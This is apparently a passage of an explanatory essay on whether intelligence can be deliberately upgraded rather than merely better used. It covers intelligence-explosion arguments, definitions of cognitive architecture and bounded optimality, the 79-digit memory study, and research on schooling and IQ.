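# Whether Intelligence Can Be Deliberately Upgraded

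## The question and the background it needs

A mind can become more capable by learning more and picking up better methods while its basic design stays the same, or by a change in the design itself. A student who spends a year on calculus improves in the first way. The student can now find the area under a curve, but their brain takes in and handles information much as it did before. Suppose instead that some treatment let the student hold twice as much in mind at once. The student would know no more calculus at first, but might now be able to follow long proofs whose early steps they used to forget before reaching the later ones. They might also go on to master subjects that they could not have mastered through any amount of study alone.

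"Architecture" here means the part of a mind or machine that stays fixed while it learns and works, and that determines how well it can do either. An architecture's ceiling is roughly the best it could do with ideal knowledge, methods and tools. The calculus course is optimisation within a fixed architecture, because it moves the student closer to the ceiling. An "upgrade" is a deliberate change that raises the ceiling. The treatment is imaginary, and people disagree about whether anything real counts as an upgrade, in humans or in machines.

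### Why forecasters care

The disagreement matters mainly because it bears on forecasts of AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

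Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well, but his prediction that it would arrive by 2000 was wrong. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) is the source for that date, and it recasts Good's argument as premises and a conclusion. Every version of the argument requires that a designer can deliberately raise intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He says the argument starts from the assumption that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence.

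Critics answer that nobody has seen a mind do this. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). This is close to claiming that no human has raised their own intelligence, but building a smarter machine is different from becoming smarter. The psychologist Richard Haier (2014) addresses raising human intelligence more directly in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*. He found no convincing evidence that any treatment, including early childhood education, had raised intelligence, but allowed that neuroscience might one day do so.

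The other side relies on much the same observation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the argument that humans developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level workings of their neural circuits. On this argument, an AI could reinvest its gains in those improvements, so its growth should outpace anything in human history. If humans really have not been upgraded, that might be a sign that minds are hard to redesign, or it might explain why human progress has been as slow as it has.

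Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort, and self-improvement gradually stops. In a "combustion", AI speeds up the whole economy, but slowly enough that people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", a system improves its own software and hardware fast enough to far surpass human intelligence before anyone has built a new chip factory.

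Fast progress alone would not show that a system is redesigning itself. The Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a vastly superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, but nobody would say it had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky gives this example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), which treats self-improvement as one part of the wider question of how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Today's leading models do write and refine their own software, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which leaves open whether those improvements can compound.

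This raises three questions. Can anyone distinguish improving a mind from using it better, in a way that holds up in difficult cases? Have humans ever upgraded themselves on a large scale, or have their gains come from knowledge, practice and tools? Which kind of change do today's AI systems undergo, and how much of it do they bring about themselves? Answering these questions requires a little background in psychology and machine learning.

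### What intelligence tests measure

Early intelligence tests were meant to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and the result, written as a percentage, became the intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old would score 125. The ratio makes little sense for adults, since it is unclear what it would mean for a forty-year-old to perform like a fifty-year-old, and modern tests don't use it. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, testers now place people on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, or occasionally 16 or 24. With a standard deviation of 15, about two thirds of people score between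 85 and 115.

An IQ score is therefore a position relative to other people, the "norm group". A score of 130 puts someone in about the top 2%. Haier stresses that it does not make them 30% smarter than someone who scores 100, because the IQ scale, unlike a ruler, has no true zero. A rise from 100 to 103 also does not mean the same as a rise from 133 to 136. And a person's score can rise without the person becoming more able. Haier gives the example of a student who takes a university entrance exam while ill and again when well. The second score is higher, but probably only because the first underestimated the student's ability.

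The choice of norm group matters a great deal when comparing generations. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, set the average for those born in 1940 at 100. On that scale, men born in 1980 averaged 108.9. If the researchers had scored the younger men against one another, the same answers would have produced an average of 100, hiding the rise.

In 1904, Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern the general factor, or *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed data from more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some of them by researchers who had denied that a general factor existed. Carroll found one every time, and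 it typically accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores. The rest came from being good at a kind of test, such as memory or speed, from being good at the particular test, and from error and luck. People's relative positions are also surprisingly stable, with scores at age 11 correlating at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

Nobody knows what *g* is. On the most common reading, it is a real attribute of a person that causes them to perform well or badly on all kinds of tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* presents this reading alongside another, in which *g* is a consequence of how people perform, much as a grade average results from a student's marks without causing them. If *g* is more like a grade average, people hoping to raise intelligence may have no single thing to raise.

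Psychologists also separate fluid from crystallised intelligence. *To g or Not to g?* defines fluid intelligence as problem solving and abstract reasoning that does not draw on previous knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the use of knowledge from experience and education. Puzzles about which abstract shape completes a pattern test fluid intelligence, while vocabulary tests measure crystallised intelligence. Deary and colleagues report that average vocabulary and general knowledge hold up fairly well into old age, while processing speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline from young or middle adulthood onwards. The imaginary treatment aims to raise fluid intelligence through working memory, whereas a calculus course adds mostly to crystallised intelligence.

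### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory keeps information available while a person thinks. Repeating a phone number backwards relies on it, because the person has to remember the digits while rearranging them. Its capacity is small, usually estimated at either about four or closer to seven "chunks" (groups of items that a person treats as one).

A standard test of working memory shows what "twice as much" would mean. A participant sees an array of coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then a second array, and has to say whether one particular square has changed colour. Someone who holds *k* of the *N* squares in mind will be right about those and will have to guess about the others. If *H* is the share of changes the person spots and *C* is the share of unchanged squares they correctly call unchanged, the effect of guessing cancels out when the two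 are added, which gives *k* = *N* × (*H* + *C* − 1). Someone who looks at eight squares, spots 70% of the changes and gets 80% of the unchanged ones right has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 + 0.8 − 1), or four, which the treatment would raise to eight.

The figure depends partly on the task. Morra, Patella and Muscella compared the squares with a test from the research tradition that favours seven in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024). They concluded that both measure the same capacity, and that the squares give an estimate about one unit lower because people use one unit to keep track of what they are supposed to be doing.

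What a person already knows also affects how they chunk information. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for a person who knows the American emergency number and James Bond. For someone who recognises none of the groups, the string is far too long to remember. Learning can therefore help a person remember more digits without any increase in working memory capacity, though anyone who counted only the digits would think the capacity had grown.

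Working memory correlates with intelligence, at 0.48 in one broad analysis and 0.85 in another that corrected for flaws in measurement. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 60 people solved abstract reasoning puzzles while doing one of four side tasks, each of which occupied a particular part of working memory. Occupying the part that directs attention made people worse at the puzzles and accounted for 15% of the differences in their scores. In a second study, the same interference accounted for 40% of the differences on tests of working memory itself. Working memory seems to affect reasoning, but something else must contribute too, so the student with double the capacity would not necessarily be twice as good at reasoning.

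### How developers make and run an AI model

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Nobody writes the rules in by hand, so what the model has learned is in the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers expose a network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then refines it. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, such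 as X-ray images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on what people prefer or, for mathematics and code, on whether the answer is right. Pretraining and post-training both change the weights.

Developers can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. One way is to build a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it things like tools, memory, web access and a way to plan its next step. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access. A company can rebuild the scaffold in an afternoon without retraining any model.

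Another way is to use more computing power at the time of answering. "Reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately said a sugar cube. One that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Developers also train such systems to reason well, and that training does change the weights. During 2025, later training and computing power at the time of answering supplied a growing share of the gains in capability, which had previously come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

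The terms "architecture" and "parameters" can mislead. Engineers use "architecture" for the layout of a network, which is narrower than the meaning given above. They use "parameters" for a model's weights, while psychologists use it for things like mental speed or the capacity of working memory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, for example, describes *g*, on one reading, as "a general parameter of cognition". Someone who says that humans have always worked with fixed parameters has the psychologists' sense in mind. In the engineers' sense the claim would be false, because learning changes the strength of connections in the brain, which are the nearest thing a person has to weights. A training run may change all of a model's weights and still leave it unclear whether the model's ceiling has moved.

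## How to tell a better mind from a mind that is better used

We can't tell whether a ceiling has moved without defining what sets it. Researchers have proposed at least four definitions, each for a different purpose: to predict what a self-improving AI would do, to explain human thought, to design programs for slow computers, and to audit AI agents that write code. The definitions give the same answer in easy cases, such as the calculus course. Harder cases include a student who learned to recall 79 digits, a child who learns to read, and a person who carries out someone else's thinking with pencil and paper.

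### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky drew his distinction in December 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He sorted everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels. The lowest is the object level, which is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is metaknowledge, which is discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as mathematics and the scientific method. The fourth is the cognitive level, which consists of the brain's own algorithms. These do most of the problem-solving, but people can't observe them. People know what they are seeing, for example, but not how their visual cortex works. The fifth is the metacognitive level, which is whatever built those algorithms. In humans, that was natural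 selection.

In these terms, farming and science added knowledge and metaknowledge while the cognitive level stayed roughly constant. Learning rewires individual brains, but the rules it follows have not changed. When people described such advances as humanity improving itself, Yudkowsky replied that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry".

An AI might be able to upgrade its own mind, which humans have not done. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, and the AI works on it with the knowledge and algorithms it already has. But if the AI stores its own memories with X, it can install the new version in itself. Its object level has then become its metacognitive level, because its work on the problem also improves its mind. A neuroscientist who found a better way for the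 hippocampus (a part of the brain essential for forming memories) to store memories could not install it in their own brain.

Yudkowsky called the boundaries between his five levels "semi-arbitrary". He also conceded that in an AI the line between algorithms and knowledge is blurred in theory, though he thought people could often find it in practice. Hanson replied that the right choice of abstraction can make almost anything look either completely new or like another example of something familiar, so he and Yudkowsky should argue about which abstractions matter. It can also be unclear what counts as "better". A new memory algorithm might store more but retrieve it more slowly, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the AI needs its memories for. The levels help to locate a change, but they can't be used to measure whether the mind can now do more.

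### What beliefs cannot change

Cognitive scientists had already been looking for the same boundary in people, under the name "functional architecture". Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs, compared the mind to a computer whose basic operations stay the same while its programs and data change. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he allowed that the architecture can change too, but much more slowly than the thoughts it supports.

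The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) for whether a feature of a person's thinking belongs to the architecture. If the feature changes in a way that makes sense given what the person believes or wants, it does not. For example, two equal lines look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has the arrowheads reversed. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal but still see them as unequal. Because the belief does not change the illusion, the illusion is a good candidate for a product of the architecture.

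People who imagine moving across a map they have memorised take longer when the distance is longer. Some psychologists concluded from this that the brain stores images in a medium with something like real distances. Pylyshyn pointed out that the effect disappeared when the instructions gave people no reason to picture a journey. He argued that people in the earlier experiments had been acting out what they believed a journey is like.

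On this view, drugs, ageing and injuries can all change the architecture, because none of them works by giving a person reasons. A pill that doubled working memory would therefore count as an upgrade, whereas a lecture on memory techniques would not. This is close to the distinction forecasters need, and unlike the five levels, it comes with an experimental test. It is less helpful with AI. Nothing a user types changes the weights of an ordinary model, so the weights look like architecture while the model is answering. But during training, text about a new discovery changes those same weights so that the model can answer questions about it, which makes them look more like beliefs. Newell's remark about speed applies here, because what counts as fixed depends on whether one is watching a conversation or a training run.

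### The best program a machine can run

It is easier to define a ceiling for a computer, because the machine and its program are separate things. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from an architecture *M*, which they define as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, it takes a program, the program's current memory and whatever the agent perceives, and it produces an updated memory and an action. Running a program *l* on *M* in an environment *E*, such as a chess tournament, leads to some course of events, and a utility function gives that course of events a score, V(*l*, *M*, *E*). An agent is "bounded optimal" if no other program that *M* can run would score higher. The ceiling is that highest score:

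ceiling of *M* in *E* = max over *l* of V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Learning is a search over *l* for a better program. An upgrade replaces *M*.

For a real computer, the maximum certainly exists. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the number of different programs the memory can hold is 2 to the power of about 67 million, a number with some 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs must do at least as well as every other, though nobody knows which one. It will not play perfect chess, because a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move but lose on time. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour "feasible" only if some program on the machine produces it at the moment it is needed, a much stricter condition than being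 computable eventually.

One of their small examples makes the ceiling easy to calculate. An agent has three rules for making a decision. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, the middle rule takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent that has not finished any rule by then gets nothing. The quick rule finishes in time 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average. The middle rule is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the slow rule 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running several rules in sequence never does better than 0.25, so that is the ceiling. An agent that starts with the quick rule can improve from 0.16 to 0.25 by learning, but no further.

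Now suppose the machine runs twice as fast with the same rules. The slow rule then takes 3.5 seconds, finishes in time in 65% of cases, and is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The ceiling has nearly doubled, which learning on the old machine could not have achieved.

Russell and Subramanian also prove that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule that takes the same time, and the agent's estimate of each rule's quality is off by at most δ, the finished program falls short of the best possible one by at most ε + 2δ. Both errors shrink with more experience, so the agent's program gets closer to the best possible one. The gains along the way can be worthwhile. In a simulated mail-sorting office, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7%, with no extra computing power.

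Under this definition, a machine's ceiling depends on its environment. One machine can have the higher ceiling for chess and the lower one for translation, so which machine is "more intelligent" depends on how much weight each task gets. The definition is also hard to apply to people, because nobody can list the programs a brain can run or put one person's program into another person's brain. The learning algorithm in Russell and Subramanian's proof is outside the agent, whereas a person has to learn with the same brain that will use what they learn. The best program for a human brain might exist without any course of study leading to it.

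### Why gains shrink under a fixed ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that write code. It describes each agent as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the model's frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which the system may rewrite. It compares W to a craftsman's hands and C to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the hands do more, but rearranging the workshop won't make them more dexterous. The ceiling, V∗(W), is the best quality the system can reach with any scaffold the model can build.

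Rewriting a scaffold can still let an agent do new things. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues imagine an agent that is stuck because one of its tests fails unpredictably. It writes a small script that isolates the fault, keeps the script, and can now check repairs that it could not check before. Its weights are the same, so in their terms the agent has moved up towards V∗(W) without changing V∗(W) itself.

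If a ceiling on quality stays fixed, the gains from repeated improvement must shrink towards zero. Suppose quality starts at V₀ and never exceeds a ceiling B, and round *t* adds a gain of *g*ₜ, which is zero or more. The gains over any number of rounds then add up to at most B − V₀. For any positive number *c*, at most (B − V₀)/*c* rounds can have gains of *c* or more, because any more such rounds would push the total above B − V₀. Since this holds however small *c* is, the gains must tend to zero.

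Suppose an agent's performance starts at 0.4 and its ceiling is 0.9. That leaves room for 0.5 of improvement, so at most 50 rounds can add 0.01 or more, and at most 500 can add 0.001 or more. If each round closes half of the remaining gap, the gains are 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. But the agent could also gain almost nothing for twenty rounds and then find an idea that adds 0.2, without any change in the ceiling. A sudden jump in performance is therefore weak evidence that anyone has raised the ceiling.

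Shrinking gains are also weak evidence of a ceiling. If round *t* adds 1/*t*, the gains (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on) tend to zero, but their total passes 10 after about 12,000 rounds and eventually exceeds any number. Scores on a test with a maximum mark of 100% have to level off no matter who takes it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on a bounded score and would not cover an unbounded measure such as transactions per second. Their experiments with coding agents can't show that a fixed ceiling causes gains to level off.

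The ceiling V∗(W) is an explicit assumption. The proof shows that if no scaffold can lift a frozen model above some level, the model's gains must shrink toward zero, but nobody has measured such a level. The limit doesn't apply to a scaffold that can change the weights, since W is then no longer frozen. A frozen model might also write a separate program better than itself, as a mediocre chess player might write a strong chess engine, and use it as a tool. V∗(W) would then have to include whatever that program can do, and could be so far above the model's ordinary performance that it hardly constrains anything.

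### The student who recalled 79 digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes the best-known human test of the distinction. It reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised an undergraduate's digit span, the number of digits he could repeat in order after hearing them once, from 7 to 79. The undergraduate was Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as about as typical a Carnegie Mellon student as they could have hoped to find.

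*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes the procedure. Faloon heard random digits at one per second and then tried to repeat them. If he succeeded, the next list was one digit longer, and if he failed, it was one digit shorter. After about half of the trials, he told the experimenters what he had been thinking.

Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day of practice he began to interpret the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits made no sense as a time, he could turn them into an age or a date, so he remembered 893 as 89.3, a very old man. Running times accounted for 62% of his codes and ages for 25%. This is like recognising 007 in a string of digits, except that Faloon deliberately built up a very large stock of such groups.

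The codes explain only part of the improvement. If Faloon could hold seven items and each item was now a group of up to four digits, he should have stopped at 28 digits. He got further because he also decided in advance where each group would go. He arranged the groups into clusters, and later the clusters into larger clusters, and at recall he went through this framework in order. Chase and Ericsson tested whether he used the framework by giving him one group and asking which came before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds on average when both groups were in the same cluster and 10 seconds when they were not.

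Two other volunteers help to separate the codes from the framework. One invented an elaborate code based on dates and times of day but never developed a framework, and after about a hundred hours she was stuck at around 18 digits. The other was also a distance runner, and the experimenters taught him Faloon's system. After 75 hours he was ahead of where Faloon had been after the same amount of practice. Explaining a system to someone can't give them a larger working memory, so this is strong evidence that what Faloon had acquired was a method.

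Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term capacity had not grown. His codes almost never covered more than four digits, he almost never tried to keep more than six digits in mind by repeating them to himself, and he settled on clusters of no more than four groups. When the experimenters read him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six consonants. This was after three months of practice, long before he reached 79 digits, so it does not show what would have happened at the end. But his digit span was already far above normal, and none of the improvement carried over to letters.

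Later research supports this conclusion. *Can short-term memory be trained?* reviews cases like Faloon's and attributes the gains to long-term memory working together with a short-term memory of fixed capacity. It also describes an experiment in which Harrison and colleagues trained people to recall letters and positions in order. Their recall of words and arrows also improved, but people who had practised a visual search task improved just as much, so the improvement was not specific to memory training.

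Chase and Ericsson seem to contradict themselves in a later report, where they propose a theory of skilled memory in which working memory grows with skill. The disagreement is mostly about words, because they count as working memory any knowledge in long-term memory that a skilled person can retrieve quickly enough to use. That certainly grew, but only for the material the person was skilled with. The same pattern appears in people who do complicated sums in their heads, whose digit span is two or three times the normal size, and in expert telegraph operators, who, as Chase and Ericsson note, could lag 15 to 20 words behind the incoming Morse code. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, say that experts "circumvent" basic limits on working memory, which seems the right word, but they add that long practice can also cause anatomical changes.

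Under all four definitions, Faloon's improvement counts as optimisation. In Yudkowsky's scheme, he added knowledge and metaknowledge. His digit span changed with what he knew about running, so by Pylyshyn's test it was never part of the architecture. In Russell and Subramanian's terms he found a better program for the same machine, and for Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues he rebuilt the workshop. His ceiling for digit recall must therefore have been at least 79 on the first day, when he managed 7. His untrained performance underestimated it by a factor of more than ten, which nobody could have known before someone found the method.

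### Reading, and a mind run by hand

Learning to read is harder to classify. It begins as knowledge, when a child learns which shapes stand for which sounds, but after some years of practice it stops behaving like knowledge. A fluent reader asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green will be slow to say "green", because they read the word even when they don't want to. By Pylyshyn's test, reading seems to belong to the architecture, like the arrowhead illusion, even though the reader learned it at school. Learning to read also changes the brain physically, so that part of the visual cortex comes to respond strongly to written words.

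Bounded optimality gives a clearer result. Nearly every healthy child can learn to read if taught, and children whose ancestors never saw writing learn as readily as anyone else, so the brain could run this program all along. With practice, reading becomes so automatic that readers can't stop themselves from doing it, but it is still a program. For the brain alone, then, reading counts as optimisation. A person with a library is a different case, because reading lets them use a memory far larger than any brain.

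The last test is an extreme case. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote that a person with paper, a pencil, an eraser and enough discipline can carry out any program that a computer can. He later played chess against a colleague by working through his own program by hand, which took about half an hour per move. Suppose somebody prints out the weights of an AI model that is much better than they are at mathematics, along with instructions for using them. They follow the instructions exactly, understand none of it, and end up with a proof they could never have found on their own. Have they become more intelligent?

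If the system is only the person, nothing has changed, because without the printout they can do only what they could before. If the system also includes the printout and the paper, it can do everything the better mind can, but very slowly. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. At ten seconds per operation, without sleep, that would take the person around 600,000 years.

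With unlimited paper and time, the two minds would have the same ceiling, because either could run the other's program. The physicist David Deutsch bases an argument for the unlimited reach of human understanding on this kind of universality. Limits on time or memory bring the difference back, which is why Russell and Subramanian insist on feasibility. Perfect chess and the printed model are both computable, but a person could not feasibly compute either one this century.

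Boundaries are just as hard to draw in AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to separate reasoning from making a new tool. An agent that writes a test for its code is reasoning about the code, but when it runs the test, it is using a new tool that lets it check repairs it could not check before.

The distinction between optimisation and upgrade only makes sense once someone has said what counts as part of the system. For forecasting, a reasonable rule is to compare the old mind and the new one with the same tools and the same amount of time. If both do equally well, the improvement was in the tools. The rule fails when a tool could do the whole task by itself, so such tools should be left out of the comparison. For example, a child and a professor with the same calculator are equally good at long division.

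### Four questions that people run together

Even with a clear boundary, arguments about upgrades often go wrong because people have different changes in mind. Some include unplanned changes, for example, while others mean only deliberate ones. The largest known increase in the ceiling of any mind, from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to humans, came from natural selection, which nobody planned. It shows that brains can improve, but not that anyone knows how to improve one, as Good's argument requires.

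Repair is different from enhancement. A person whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone may think slowly and forget things, and treatment can reverse that. The treatment acts on the brain's chemistry rather than on beliefs, so it changes the architecture by Pylyshyn's test, and it may raise the patient's intelligence test score considerably. But it only restores the ability the patient would have had with a healthy thyroid. Even a long record of successful repairs would not show that anyone has pushed a healthy brain beyond its normal range.

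An AI company that trains a new model and retires the old one has produced a successor without making the old model more capable. Chollet's remark was about successors, while Haier's review was about changing a living person. For forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a successor may do just as well as an improved original, provided it can build a successor of its own. But a person who hopes to become more intelligent will care a great deal about the difference.

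Speed and quality are also easy to confuse. Yudkowsky mentions an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it rewrites itself, it might become 50% faster, but only once. It has changed its own code, as the AI with the memory algorithm did, but it produces the same output as before and is no better at compiling. By contrast, the agent with three decision rules did better on a faster machine because it then had time to use its best rule before the deadline. Extra speed can improve results on tasks with a time limit, but not on tasks that the mind would fail however long it had.

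### How large a change counts as substantial

A cup of coffee may make a tired person slightly sharper for an hour, but it would be unreasonable to call this an upgrade. Any threshold for what counts as an upgrade will be a convention, but setting it in advance prevents people from moving it to suit the case.

For people, a reasonable threshold is a lasting gain of about one standard deviation in general ability beyond what normal health provides. That is 15 IQ points, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 84th percentile. Taking the same kind of test twice often raises a score by a few points, so a much lower threshold would count many people who had only become used to the questions. Because the gain has to be in general ability, it should show up on many kinds of test, including ones the person has never practised. Faloon gained dozens of standard deviations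 on one test but had no detectable gain when he switched to letters. A treatment that added five points to everybody's IQ would fall short of this threshold, though it would be well worth having and might do a great deal of good across a whole country.

AI models have no natural population to serve as a norm group, and a percentage gain on a benchmark depends on which questions its makers chose. A more useful threshold is reliable success on tasks that the earlier system could not do with any known scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions supplied to the model. An occasional lucky success among hundreds of attempts does not count, nor does a success the earlier system could match if given the new system's tools and instructions. Faster answers count only if they make new tasks possible within a realistic time limit.

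The word "known" makes every positive verdict provisional, because nobody can try all possible scaffolds. OpenAI's safety framework, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote, treats a single measurement of a model's capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". One good scaffold for the old model is enough to show that a new model is *not* an upgrade for some task, but showing that it is one takes a long and varied series of failures by the old model. Even then, somebody may later find a scaffold that works, the equivalent of Faloon's running times.

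## Whether schooling, practice and modern life have raised human intelligence

Faloon's digit span rose from 7 to 79 without any sign that his memory had grown, so a higher test score is not enough to show an upgrade. The most promising candidates for raising human intelligence are schooling, working-memory training, and whatever made people born late in the twentieth century outscore people born early in it. All three are associated with higher scores on some tests. It is harder to tell whether general ability rose too. The threshold set above requires a lasting gain of about 15 IQ points across many kinds of test.

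### What a year of school adds

People who spend longer at school do better on intelligence tests. This alone is little evidence that schooling raises scores, because children who do well on the tests also tend to stay at school longer, and researchers can't randomly choose which children leave early. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, found 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that used one of three designs to get around this problem.

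Some studies tested the same people before and after their education diverged. Among people with equal scores in childhood, each extra year of education was associated with about 1.2 more IQ points later on. Other studies used changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare the military entrance test scores of young men from places that had switched and places that had not, and they found that an extra year of school added about 3.7 points. Studies of this kind found an average gain of 2.1 points. The remaining studies used the cutoff dates for starting school, which can put two children born a few days apart in different school years. In these studies, the extra year added 5.2 points.

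Averaging all the estimates gives 3.4 points per year, but that doesn't show that twelve years of school add 40 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, and they suspected that later years add less. The birthday figure is also raised by tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, on which gains averaged 6.2 points, against 3.8 on the other tests. None of the birthday studies followed the children into adulthood.

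The lowest of the three figures may also be too high. Suppose two girls both score 110 at age 12, one on a lucky day and the other on an unlucky one. The unlucky girl is abler, so she is more likely to go to university, and she will probably score higher at 30 whether or not university helped her. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this criticism and finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the model allows for unreliable tests. Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, so their figure of about two points a year deserves the most weight. That gain also seems to last, since it was no smaller among people in their seventies than among 18-year-olds.

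If the gains from each year of schooling add up, two points a year could exceed the 15-point threshold over a school career. But most of the studies reported scores on particular tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether general ability had risen.

### Whether the gain is general

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied that question in 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test as Scottish schoolchildren in 1947. At about 70, they took ten varied tests. The researchers compared three explanations of how education had affected the later scores. Education might have raised *g*, which then raised scores across the tests. It might have raised *g* and also directly raised scores on some tests. Or it might have improved particular skills without raising *g*.

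If education works through *g*, it should help most on the tests that depend most on *g*. The explanation in which education has no effect on *g* fitted the data best, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. Education had its strongest direct link with a test of remembering stories, and no detectable direct link with three tests that involve holding and rearranging information, such as repeating digits backwards. Schooling therefore seemed to help least with the capacity that the imaginary treatment was supposed to double. An earlier study of the same people had also found no link between education and reaction time.

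This is good evidence, but it comes from only one cohort, and all three explanations fitted the data fairly well. The participants had taken only one test at 11, so the researchers could not measure how much each person's *g* had changed. A general benefit might also have faded over sixty years.

*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* used birthdays to estimate the effect of schooling on 6,567 American children aged about 9 to 11. Schooling improved crystallised intelligence the most (an effect of 0.13), followed by fluid intelligence (0.10) and working memory (0.09). *Assigned vs. observed relative age* found that third graders outperformed second graders on every cognitive measure, and it questions whether biological maturity explains most such differences.

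Petrova (2025), in *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation*, reports that school also improves executive functions, the skills people use to control their behaviour and pursue goals. She writes that it appears to "upgrade the fundamental operating system" of children's brains. That metaphor goes beyond the evidence, since a child who has spent a year sitting still and following instructions may do better on a test of self-control because they have practised it. Higher scores could reflect either of two effects described in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*. Knowledge can give people better strategies and make them better at taking tests, or the stimulation of school might change the brain in a way that helps more widely.

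Even a clear effect on *g* would not show that anyone's ceiling had risen. Suppose school taught children to check their answers. The habit would raise scores on nearly every test, so it could look just like a rise in general ability. But a child who can pick up the habit at school already had a brain capable of using it, just as a child who learns to read already had a brain capable of reading.

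### Training that was supposed to transfer

Schools exist mainly to teach particular subjects, whereas working-memory training aims to improve general ability directly. If working memory limits how well people reason, enlarging it should improve their reasoning about everything.

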